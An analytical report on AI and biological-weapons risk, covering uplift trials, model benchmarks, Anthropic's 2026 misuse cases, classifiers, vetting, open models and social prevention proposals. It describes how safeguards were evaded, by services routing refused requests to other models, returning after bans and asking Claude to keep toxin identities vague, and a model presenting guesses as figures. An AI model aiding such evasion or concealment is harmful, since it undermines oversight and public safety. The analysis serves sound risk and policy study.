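In other respects an attacker might have it easier. He could work for longer than eight weeks, study at night, ask a friend, and build or buy better tools to use with the AI. He might also be more determined than a volunteer paid by the hour. The average result for 77 volunteers is a poor guide to what the most able person in a population of millions could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. According to METR, researchers do not yet know whether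 such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

Another difference is that the laboratory trial used models with their filters turned off. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Yet when Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check the review, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject. The effect of safeguards evidently depends on the model, the date and the request.

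These studies measure how well people do at some of the early work, under conditions an attacker wouldn't have, so they don't measure the success rate, s, in the formula for the chance of an attack. They also don't measure the attempt rate, since nobody in them was trying to hurt anyone.

### Much stronger systems

As of early December 2026, no one was known to have repeated Active Site's trial with 2026 models, so the evidence about newer systems comes mainly from other kinds of test. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic assessed in September, scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.22 for the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that on three of four knowledge benchmarks, OpenAI's model outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested.

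AI does worse on tests that are closer to daily laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, which may not always have been the only sensible choice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that benchmarks built around images from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures that laboratory workers see all the time. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes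 a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Anthropic also ran a small exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included an expert in plant diseases. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. This suggests that AI can make up for much of the difference in specialist knowledge between biologists, at least in written plans, but the exercise had no comparison group without AI.

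The gap between a biologist and a beginner is wider. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to give overly optimistic answers and present guesses as figures. It readily corrected its errors when challenged, but people who didn't know how to challenge it were more likely to carry those errors forward. A better model would make fewer errors for a novice to miss. Anthropic can't say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, but it takes precautions as if it would.

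After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only slow change, predicting that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure on core task 2 began with bad planning, and before newer models stopped making some of the same mistakes. The forecasts now look low, though nobody can say by how much.

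An AI that was always right would prevent the planning failures, but it would probably help less with slips of the hand and the time people need to practise. Researchers could estimate how much perfect advice would help novices by adding a third group to the next trial, in which beginners can call a human expert whenever they like. If most of this group succeeded, a sufficiently good AI adviser could presumably help other beginners succeed too, but if most still failed, even a superintelligent adviser might not be enough until it had robots to do the work.

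## The biology cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic described people who had used its Claude models for real biological research that could have supported weapons development. Active Site's laboratory volunteers, by contrast, knew they were taking part in a test. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers many kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to fake dating apps, and includes five biology cases. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence like this before. The people in the biology cases were all working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

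### Five research projects

In May, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. Classifiers are separate AI systems that check conversations with the main model and stop those they flag as dangerous. The applicants wanted to alter a virus so that it would spread more easily and escape the immune system. This work, called gain-of-function research, can help scientists design vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It traced the request to an online service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other AI companies involved. The service's operator returned within days, and Claude later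 helped edit write-ups of the same research.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning a study of how a bird virus adapts to mammals. The results could help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but they could also help someone create one, and a laboratory accident could release it. The scientist seemed to work at a credible institution but used an anonymous account. Because classifiers guarded Anthropic's better models, all of this work took place on its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical.

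A third user had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The research was for a state-associated laboratory and concerned the genes that certain viruses use to evade the immune system. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the work, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

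The other two projects involved toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing improved versions to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the same system could have produced paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Claude did most of what both researchers asked.

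The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* makes the safeguards sound more effective than they were. Claude gave at least some help in all five cases. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, which its rules prohibit regardless of what the user is working on.

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He would want to know what the researchers had published, who paid them, and whether there was other evidence that their country had such a programme. All the diseases involved are current threats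 to public health, he said, and armies study diseases to protect their own troops. The scientists' secrecy is more suspicious, but scientists in a country that Anthropic does not serve may simply want the same tools as their colleagues elsewhere.

Even the scientists might not know that they are working on a weapon. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

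### Why scientists and not loners?

Unlike the disturbed loner in Amodei's argument, these people already had training and institutions behind them, and Claude mainly saved them time. Yet many experts worry about unskilled attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70% said AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would make such work possible for less skilled people and states, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

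Part of the explanation is how Anthropic found and chose its cases. It published the most notable ones rather than a typical sample. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", a method that will find scientists who work for states. That search found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scientists also leave more evidence because they have long technical conversations, and these scientists were also breaking Anthropic's location rules. Someone in the United States who asks one alarming question and is refused leaves much less evidence, and Anthropic does not report how many people did that.

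However, open malice should be easier to detect than a dubious grant application, and Anthropic regards such malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. If an unskilled person had spent weeks pressing Claude for help with a biological weapon, the company would probably have noticed, and the case would have been more striking than any of the five it reported. Anthropic reported no such case, which suggests that such people are rare, give up quickly or use other models.

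It does not suggest that they don't exist. The invented values used earlier imply ten attempts a year worldwide, or about seven in eight months. If one in five of the people making them used Claude, there is about a one in four chance that Anthropic would see none of them, even if it caught everyone who tried with Claude.

In the same publication, Anthropic also reported individuals carrying out cyberattacks that a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. A politically motivated hacker and several unconnected criminals each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic's investigators can therefore recognise this kind of misuse when it happens in computing. But stealing data pays, takes hours or days, and needs no laboratory. The lack of similar cases in biology could be due to weaker motives, harder work or better safeguards, and five cases cannot show which.

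### What terrorists have done with AI

Terrorists have so far used AI mostly for propaganda. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives several examples. A group affiliated with al-Qaeda offered workshops on making propaganda images with AI, along with a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch has reportedly run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023, and has released fake news bulletins about attacks.

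The brief contains less about attacks themselves. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. As with the Palm Springs bomber, this does not show that the chatbot's answers made a difference.

Byman and Subrahmanian argue that uptake has been slow because terrorist groups are conservative about weapons. A new method that fails can waste scarce money, embarrass the group and expose its members. Guns and bombs already work, and they accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make the least competent attackers modestly better. They doubt it will produce many highly sophisticated attacks, because attackers still panic, make mistakes and run out of money.

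They think biological weapons have particularly little appeal for most groups. Even the Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. But they see a greater danger in cults and in people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society in general and want it to collapse. Such people have no supporters to protect. The brief is reassuring only about organisations with political aims, while Amodei's argument is mostly about cults and nihilistic extremists.

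Anthropic's account contains a better example of AI as a technical adviser than anything in the brief. A cell in northern Yemen, which The New York Times identifies as part of the Houthi militia, used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers for its missile programmes. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third checked the code. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Aum Shinrikyo lacked this kind of help. But the Yemeni cell already had expertise and hardware, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell got a working weapon into service.

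### Keeping the means out of reach

The five biology cases show how far the first methods of restricting access to the means of killing can go. AI companies start by training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model, absolutely forbids helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Amodei accepts that people can trick any model into breaking its rules, so Anthropic added classifiers in mid-2025 as a second line of defence. The classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users on some models. They are meant to prevent weeks of step-by-step guidance through a weapons project, so Amodei thinks a user who gets one forbidden fact out of Claude has not defeated them.

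A classifier can detect a dangerous subject, but it can't reliably determine why someone is asking. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. By design, they didn't block the toxin projects, because rules strict enough to do so would also have blocked a lot of drug research. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through vetted access, which limits them to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

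Vetting should work well against a loner, who has no institution to vouch for him. It would be less effective against a trusted insider such as Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, who would presumably have passed. Access to some specialised biological software is already restricted, though much of it is open to anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI may weaken these restrictions as it gains some of the specialised tools' capabilities.

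Gene-synthesis screening comes later in the process and works whichever AI system a customer has used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences before they fill it. Many apparently don't do this well. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order that contained the sequence of a pandemic virus. He proposes making screening compulsory, in addition to safeguards on AI. There is good reason to do so, because even two companies that filled such orders would leave a gap.

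A company can also delay or withhold a model. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that, in August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to sell a model its staff were already using heavily, and OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

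Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, mainly to protect it against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. In a passage of his essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If one company holds back a model for longer than its lead, another will offer similar abilities.

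### Models that nobody can withdraw

Refusals, classifiers and vetting all depend on a company running the model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Once someone has a copy, the developer cannot see what they ask it, ban them or take the model back, even if testers later discover that it is more dangerous than they thought.

CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026, and noted that many independent developers have little reason to build in safeguards. Most of these models are small or are variations on one another, and few could teach anyone much virology. The danger therefore depends more on how good the best models are than on how many there are, and Byman and Subrahmanian think the best are probably not far behind the leading companies' models.

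Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, makes the gap smaller. Anthropic says that seven Chinese companies have done this to Claude without permission since February, and that Alibaba collected answers from more than 151 million exchanges in a single campaign between May and July 2026. According to Anthropic, the new model gains Claude's abilities but not its safeguards. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied conversations hardly mention biology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in complaining about competitors who copy its product, but a developer who copies Claude's answers does have to build its own safeguards, and may not bother.

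A careless company can make other companies' safeguards less effective even if it never publishes a model. If an attacker can choose among ten companies, improving the safeguards at nine achieves little while the tenth remains careless. When Claude refused to help with the altered virus, the service the scientists were using passed such requests to another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered.

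Competition makes this worse. Amodei fears that companies will drop classifiers to save money, each expecting its rivals to do the same. When Anthropic published its cases in September, no US law required it to have classifiers, and no federal policy required anyone to test new models for biological dangers. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called this "the more serious bad news", as Gounder reports. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a law would deal with a careless American company, but the government could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, and other countries would need their own laws for their developers.

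Restrictions on AI companies therefore delay misuse, perhaps by a year or so if open models stay about that far behind. The delay may be longer for people who give up easily, as many disturbed loners might. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had intermediaries who worked hard to keep their access, and few loners have such help.

### Defending against an outbreak

Defence against disease has the advantage of working whoever the attacker is and whichever AI he used. It also helps against natural epidemics, so the money is not wasted if nobody attacks. Amodei lists several kinds:

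- **Early detection**, through continuous monitoring for new outbreaks.
- **Cleaner indoor air**, including a type of ultraviolet light, called far-UVC, that disinfects the air.
- **Protective equipment**, such as better masks. He suggests that governments promise in advance to buy it at an agreed price in an emergency, so that suppliers have a reason to keep stocks.
- **Fast vaccines and treatments**, including mRNA vaccines, which scientists can design to match a particular virus.

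AI can help with much of this. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that it could help scientists work out the make-up of a new virus and develop and produce a vaccine faster, and help doctors diagnose patients more quickly. Byman and Subrahmanian add that it can help the police notice suspicious purchases and connect scattered pieces of evidence, though with the risks to liberty that any surveillance brings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls AI one of the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously.

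AI may not help defenders as much as it helps attackers, so the danger could grow even though defenders have real advantages. Defenders have thousands of laboratories, can work openly, and could get the strongest models first through vetted access. An attacker has to work in secret with whatever he can get.

Amodei replies that equal help does not produce equal results, because a disease can spread faster than people can respond to it. Suppose an outbreak starts with ten cases and doubles every five days. There would be about 10,000 cases after 50 days and about ten million after 100. If AI cut the time needed to stop the outbreak from 100 days to 50, it would prevent 99.9% of the cases. Cutting it from 300 days to 150 would achieve almost nothing, since by then the disease would have run out of people to infect. Real outbreaks slow down when frightened people stay at home, but even then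 a faster response helps greatly only if it comes before most of the infections have happened.

Getting it below that threshold is hard, even with excellent AI. Software can design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. Jetelina expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, which slows both would-be attackers and the people trying to stop them.

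Clean air and masks avoid much of this problem because they can be in place before the outbreak begins. If each patient would normally infect two others, preventing just over half of those infections shrinks the outbreak, even if nobody has identified the disease. Amodei's asymmetry is a stronger argument against relying on vaccines than against defence in general. But somebody has to pay for equipment in millions of buildings before there is an emergency. Amodei accepts that technology could eventually favour defenders.

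### Are present controls enough?

The case that fears of AI-assisted biological attacks are exaggerated is stronger than Amodei's essay suggests. Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. The scientists in Anthropic's cases needed laboratories as well as advice, and the classifiers blocked or limited the work on altered viruses, which Anthropic most wanted to stop. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with unrestricted AI did no better overall than those without it. Jetelina adds that viruses tend to be either very deadly or very contagious, and that changing this is hard but not impossible. Byman and Subrahmanian favour stronger safeguards, but still expect the reality to be less extreme than pessimists fear.

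Jetelina wonders whether some of the alarm is meant to make the technology look powerful before AI companies sell shares to the public. But that motive is a poor explanation for the November pause, which has kept new products off the market.

All this is good evidence about the models and users of the past year or two. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because people's failures with a mediocre model don't show how they would do with an excellent one. Anthropic, which knows its own controls better than any outsider, has decided that they are not good enough for its next models. A sceptic could fairly answer that this is how the system should work, since the company found the weakness and held the models back before anyone got hurt. But that is enough only if every other developer of equally capable models does the same, including those that publish their models for download.

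## Proposals to reduce the number of people who want mass killing

Controls on AI and laboratory supplies will probably always have gaps, and the danger they pose depends on how many people look for them. Several writers have proposed ways to reduce that number, from drugs that would make people kinder to better teaching for three-year-olds. Most of them had terrorism or technology in general in mind.

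### Making people morally better

The boldest proposal is to change human nature. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that our moral instincts are out of date. They suit the life people led for most of history, in groups small enough for everyone to know each other and with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Since the middle of the twentieth century, a few states have been able to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to in this century, with AI among the possible means. Like Bostrom, they expect that at least a few people would want to destroy it.

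The argument also depends on the claim that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. John Harris, a philosopher who has long criticised them, called the claim "manifestly absurd" and pointed out that a vaccine can save as many lives as an epidemic would have taken. Persson and Savulescu reply that the World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, and that the campaign had to reach every country. They seem to be right about what one person can do in a day. Over longer periods, people who help have an advantage because others will join them, whereas a mass murderer has trouble finding accomplices. That advantage shrinks if AI can do the accomplices' work.

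Persson and Savulescu would strengthen two dispositions, altruism and the sense of justice. They support moral education but doubt that it is enough, because many people know what is right but don't do it. They think humanity has progressed much less morally than technically since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates. So they would add genetic or other biological methods, which they call moral bioenhancement.

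Persson and Savulescu offer only indirect evidence that such methods could work. Identical twins resemble each other in their sense of justice, which suggests that it is partly biological. Women seem on average to be more empathetic than men and commit far fewer murders, so Persson and Savulescu suggest using biomedical means to make men more like women, or at least more like the gentler men. But knowing that a trait has a biological basis isn't the same as knowing how to change it. The one existing treatment they discuss is hormonal castration for paedophiles, which weakens a desire without making the person kinder.

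*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2011) summarises Harris's three main objections to changing emotions directly: it would do little to improve people, would take away their freedom, and might make them morally worse.

Harris argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement, to be effective, must consist largely of better thinking. He gives the example of racists, whose false beliefs can be corrected by teaching. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) also disputes that anyone can pursue cognitive and moral enhancement separately. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps against racism, but they note that a person can know racist beliefs are false and still react with hostility to foreigners. Their reply also applies to some extent to mass killers, since Shoko Asahara's doctor presumably knew that murder was wrong.

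Persson and Savulescu answer the objection about freedom by arguing that a good person who cannot bring himself to commit murder is no less free than a murderer. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they also defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and prevent only the atrocious ones. They think it would leave people with plenty of freedom, and that protecting victims would justify the loss of the rest. However, the machine would not reduce the number of people who want to kill. It is a form of preventive policing that acts on people's minds, and as with Bostrom's surveillance system, the problem is that somebody has to decide what it will stop.

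The worry about making people worse is more serious here. Douglas, who defends weakening emotions that get in the way of moral behaviour, concedes that Harris might develop this worry into a more troubling objection. Some people who want to end the world have, in one sense, too much sympathy. The Palm Springs bomber's philosophy began with horror at suffering, and a treatment that increased his compassion without changing his beliefs might have made him more determined.

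People also disagree about what counts as a moral improvement. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments on both sides, lists this among the main points of dispute. So does *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, the plan for a newer review of one class of drugs that might improve people morally. In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that if a biomedical technology can shape behaviour, people are much more likely to use it for ill than for good. For example, Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Asahara, conditioned his doctor to accept violence, and he would have wanted a pill that did the same.

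In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, Andersson (2014) argues that the moral failings that make enhancement desirable would also prevent it from working. This is a particular problem for preventing mass murder, because people who want to kill are unlikely to volunteer for treatment. A voluntary programme would therefore mostly improve people who were already harmless. A compulsory one would have to cover nearly everyone on Earth, since nobody can tell in advance who is dangerous, and it would need a government with powers that many people would fear more than they fear the killers.

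A voluntary programme could still help indirectly, even if it changed no would-be killer's mind. Bostrom suggests in a note that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might cooperate better and support stronger institutions against catastrophe.

### Opposing totalitarianism

Ćirković wants to reduce the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation, without redesigning people. He thinks Bostrom paid too little attention to who belongs to this group, and that researchers should ask which experiences make people join it. His main answer is exposure to totalitarianism, so he proposes limiting the spread of totalitarian governments, ideologies and movements, and deradicalising the people they have already affected.

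He says totalitarianism could have this effect in two ways. Some people absorb the ideology's contempt for life, which he illustrates with the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!" Others, often victims of totalitarianism, become so disappointed in humanity that they lose all sympathy for it. He hopes that people who have turned against a totalitarian system will be easier to win back, because their opposition suggests they still have a working moral sense. He argues that deradicalisation would be worthwhile even if it never reached everyone, because it would provide more time.

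The cases discussed so far give this only partial support. Kaczynski, Breivik, Lubitz, the Columbine killers and the Palm Springs bomber all lived in democracies. Asahara founded his cult in one too, though Ćirković counts totalitarian movements as well as governments, and Aum was run like a small totalitarian state. Famous cases are not a fair sample, since journalists in closed countries can't investigate freely, but they do show that some would-be mass killers would remain even if every dictatorship fell. Even in the novel that gave Ćirković his main example, the heroine's chief accomplice is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not tyranny.

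Ćirković says that the subject needs more research, and he offers no tested programme or estimate of how many people one would reach. His narrower claim, that heavy-handed security can produce extremists, has wider support. According to the United Nations' *Plan of Action to Prevent Violent Extremism* (2015), governments that profile particular groups, use intrusive surveillance or prolong states of emergency "tend to generate more violent extremists". The plan gives no figures for this and concerns terrorism generally.

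### Shaping intent

Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, distinguishes two ways to prevent deliberate biological attacks. In a 2022 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, she calls them "shaping intent" and "constraining capabilities". She thinks shaping intent is much more promising with states than with terrorists. Most states have political, military and economic goals that other states can influence, but many violent groups do not. She quotes Lawrence Kerr's claim that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups in the world. That number is less alarming than it may sound, because a group can expect the end of the world without wanting to bring it about.

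Yassif concludes that the authorities could never be confident that no group anywhere wanted to cause a biological catastrophe. She prefers to make dangerous materials, services and knowledge harder to get, and to improve the chances of catching people who try. But she judges efforts to change intent by a stricter standard than restrictions on capability. She rejects relying on efforts to change intent because some groups would still want to attack, yet she accepts that restrictions will sometimes fail, and counts them as a success if they reduce the number of people with both the means and the wish to attack. By that measure, a programme that led fewer people to want to attack would also succeed, even if it did nothing to restrict the means.

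The United Nations has a much more detailed plan for reducing the number of people who want to commit violence. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, presented it in December 2015. By then, more than 30,000 people from over 100 countries had gone to join extremist groups in Syria, Iraq and elsewhere. He argued that security measures alone had not stopped extremism from spreading.

The plan divides the causes into push factors and pull factors. Push factors are the conditions in which extremism grows, such as unemployment, discrimination, corrupt or repressive government, long wars and brutal prisons. Pull factors are the personal motives and relationships that draw in a particular person, such as a charismatic leader or a friend who is already a member. The final trigger can be torture, or something as ordinary as being refused a personal loan.

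Among its many recommendations, the plan asks governments to:

- align their development policies with the UN's goals for ending poverty, improving schools and reducing inequality;
- invest in education, particularly between the ages of three and eight;
- help young people find work or start businesses;
- give vulnerable people personal mentors;
- offer education, jobs and counselling to people who leave violent groups.

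Health has a smaller role, mostly as care for victims and counselling for people who have been involved in violence.

The plan acknowledges that its evidence was weak, because there were no authoritative statistics on how individuals become radicalised and researchers agreed on little. Whole populations live with the push factors, but only a few people turn to violence. If preventing attacks is the only aim, the push factors are therefore inefficient targets, because a government would have to improve the lives of perhaps a million people to reach one of those few. Governments have other good reasons to improve those lives, so the security benefit need not justify the effort on its own. A good deal of research has examined the separate question of whether better schools and higher incomes reduce terrorism at all.

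The plan would also work better against some attackers than others. It was written with groups such as the Islamic State in mind, which need recruits, money and the "tacit support" of sympathisers. Winning over the sympathisers can cripple such a group, but it would do little to stop someone who works alone, has no supporters to lose and gets technical help from AI.

The General Assembly only recommended that governments consider the parts of the plan that suited them, the United Nations (2017) reported. Support has since become less certain. In July 2026, when the Assembly reviewed its wider counter-terrorism strategy, which includes addressing the conditions that lead to terrorism, it had to put the text to a vote for the first time. The text passed by 140 votes to 3, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. The United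 States voted against it, objecting in part to references to the 2030 Agenda, which contains the goals on poverty, schooling and inequality.

Almost every country still supports the strategy on paper, but Saul (2026) notes in *A House Divided* that there is no mechanism for reviewing whether they follow it. He also says that when the UN tries to measure its counter-terrorism office's work, it tends to count things instead of judging their effects. Tajikistan's delegate gave similar counts in the July debate, announcing that his country had made over 4,000 anti-extremist videos and sent more than eight million text messages, without showing whether they changed anyone's mind.

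### Proposals that mention AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio comes closer to proposing a response to AI risk that addresses the root causes of violence. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (Bengio, 2023), he considers what might lead a "genocidal human" to build or instruct an AI system to destroy humanity. He mentions anger, often caused by injustice; hatred that comes from racism, conspiracy theories or cults; sociopathy; and psychotic episodes. Like Amodei, he thinks such people have usually lacked the means to cause a catastrophe.

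In his summary, Bengio calls for much more research on AI and on "the design of a global society that is safer for humanity", but does not specify which policies would make society safer, whom they should reach or how to tell whether they worked. The causes of violence he names would need very different remedies. Psychiatric care can help someone with psychosis, and fairer courts might prevent some anger, but it is hard to see what either would do for a sociopath. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio also says that the profits from AI should benefit everyone, but he presents this as a principle for governing very powerful AI, not as a way to reduce the number of killers.

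Proposals to use health care, schooling or greater equality specifically against AI-enabled killing are less developed than proposals for restricting AI. The social proposals do not yet include details that companies and governments could debate, as they already can with model testing and DNA screening.

AI could also increase the number of people who want to kill. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI is creating conditions for political violence whether or not violent people use it. It draws on Mauro Lubrano's research into the grievances behind anti-technology extremism, which include lost jobs, growing inequality, alienation and a loss of meaning. If this is right, sharing the gains from AI more widely might improve security as well as fairness. But most political violence falls far short of mass murder. Someone who blames AI for the loss of his job has more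 obvious targets than humanity as a whole, and may not want an AI system's help.

### Would having half as many would-be killers help?

Bostrom doubts that changing people's preferences would offer much protection against a technology that made mass destruction easy. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5% or 10%. He explains the assumption behind these figures but does not show the calculation, which can be reconstructed as follows.

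Let K be the number of willing people it would take to devastate civilisation once a new technology had made it easy for an average person to kill on a huge scale. K would be 1 if one person could kill everyone, and might be in the hundreds or thousands if each person could destroy only a city. Since nobody knows how destructive the technology will be, Bostrom suggests a log-uniform distribution for K, which treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. For example, K would be about as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100.

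Devastation follows if R, the number of willing people, is at least K. If K can be anything from 1 up to some maximum M, and M is larger than R, the probability of devastation is:

P = log R ÷ log M

Halving R subtracts log 2 from the top of the fraction, so the risk falls by log 2 ÷ log R of its original value, and M cancels out. If R is 8,000, or one person in a million, the risk falls by 0.301 ÷ 3.90, or about 8%. Bostrom's 10% corresponds to about a thousand willing people and his 5% to about a million.

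The fall is small because halving R from 8,000 to 4,000 makes a difference only if K lies between the two. For example, if ten people would be enough, 4,000 are as dangerous as 8,000.

Bostrom's own illustration is even less encouraging. He supposes that a new technology might be about equally likely to let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Even in the mildest case, 1,200 attackers would be enough to reach his threshold for devastation. Halving the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 would therefore not prevent devastation in any of the five cases. More than 85% of the 8,000 would have to change their minds to prevent it in even the mildest case.

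All this assumes that every willing person makes an attack and succeeds. The formula from the easy-nukes thought experiment, 1 − exp(−Rp), instead assumes each has only a small chance, p, of succeeding in a given year. The table applies it to the same 8,000 people and to half as many. The values of p are invented, and the calculations in the rest of this discussion are the report's own.

| Yearly chance of success per willing person (p) | Yearly chance of an attack with 8,000 willing people | With 4,000 | Fall in risk | Time until an attack is as likely as not |
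|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 50% | 87 years, rising to 173 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55% | 33% | 40% | 10 months, rising to 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 2% | 1 month, rising to 2 |

Halving the number of willing people halves the risk when success is very rare, but hardly changes it when success is common, because somebody among the remaining half would probably still succeed. The waiting time doubles in every row, but an extra 86 years is worth far more than an extra month.

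One model gives a fall in risk of 8% and the other a fall of up to 50%, mainly because their assumptions about how easy it is to succeed differ. If p is equally likely to lie in any tenfold range from one in a million up to certain success, the average yearly risk is 69% with 8,000 willing people and 64% with 4,000. That is a fall of about 7%, close to Bostrom's figure. If p is just as uncertain but cannot be higher than one in 1,000, halving the group reduces the average risk from 38% to 28%, or by about a quarter. Bostrom's figure is low because he is considering a world that already has a Type-1 vulnerability, where success is easy almost by definition.

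As far as anyone knows, the technology is not yet easy to use. Aum failed with biological weapons, only nine of 153 novices completed the main tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial, and nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. Reducing the number of willing people should therefore help more now than it would once that changes.

Reducing the number of people who want mass killing could still save many lives when it barely changes the chance of at least one attack, provided each attack did limited damage. In the last row of the table, the expected number of successful attacks falls from eight a year to four. If each killed a million people, four million fewer people would die each year on average. Bostrom's calculation leaves this out because it measures only whether deaths and losses pass the threshold for devastation. The benefit would disappear if the first attack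 could kill everyone.

Halving the group may also have less effect than these calculations suggest, because programmes might not reach the most dangerous people. The UN plan notes that many members of extremist groups have little education, but some highly educated members have played important roles. Suppose that a tenth of the willing people account for nine-tenths of the expected successful attacks. A programme that halved the group by persuading only less able members would reduce the expected number of successful attacks by less than 6%. If AI made everyone in the group about equally capable, it would matter less which half changed their minds, but attacks would also succeed more often.

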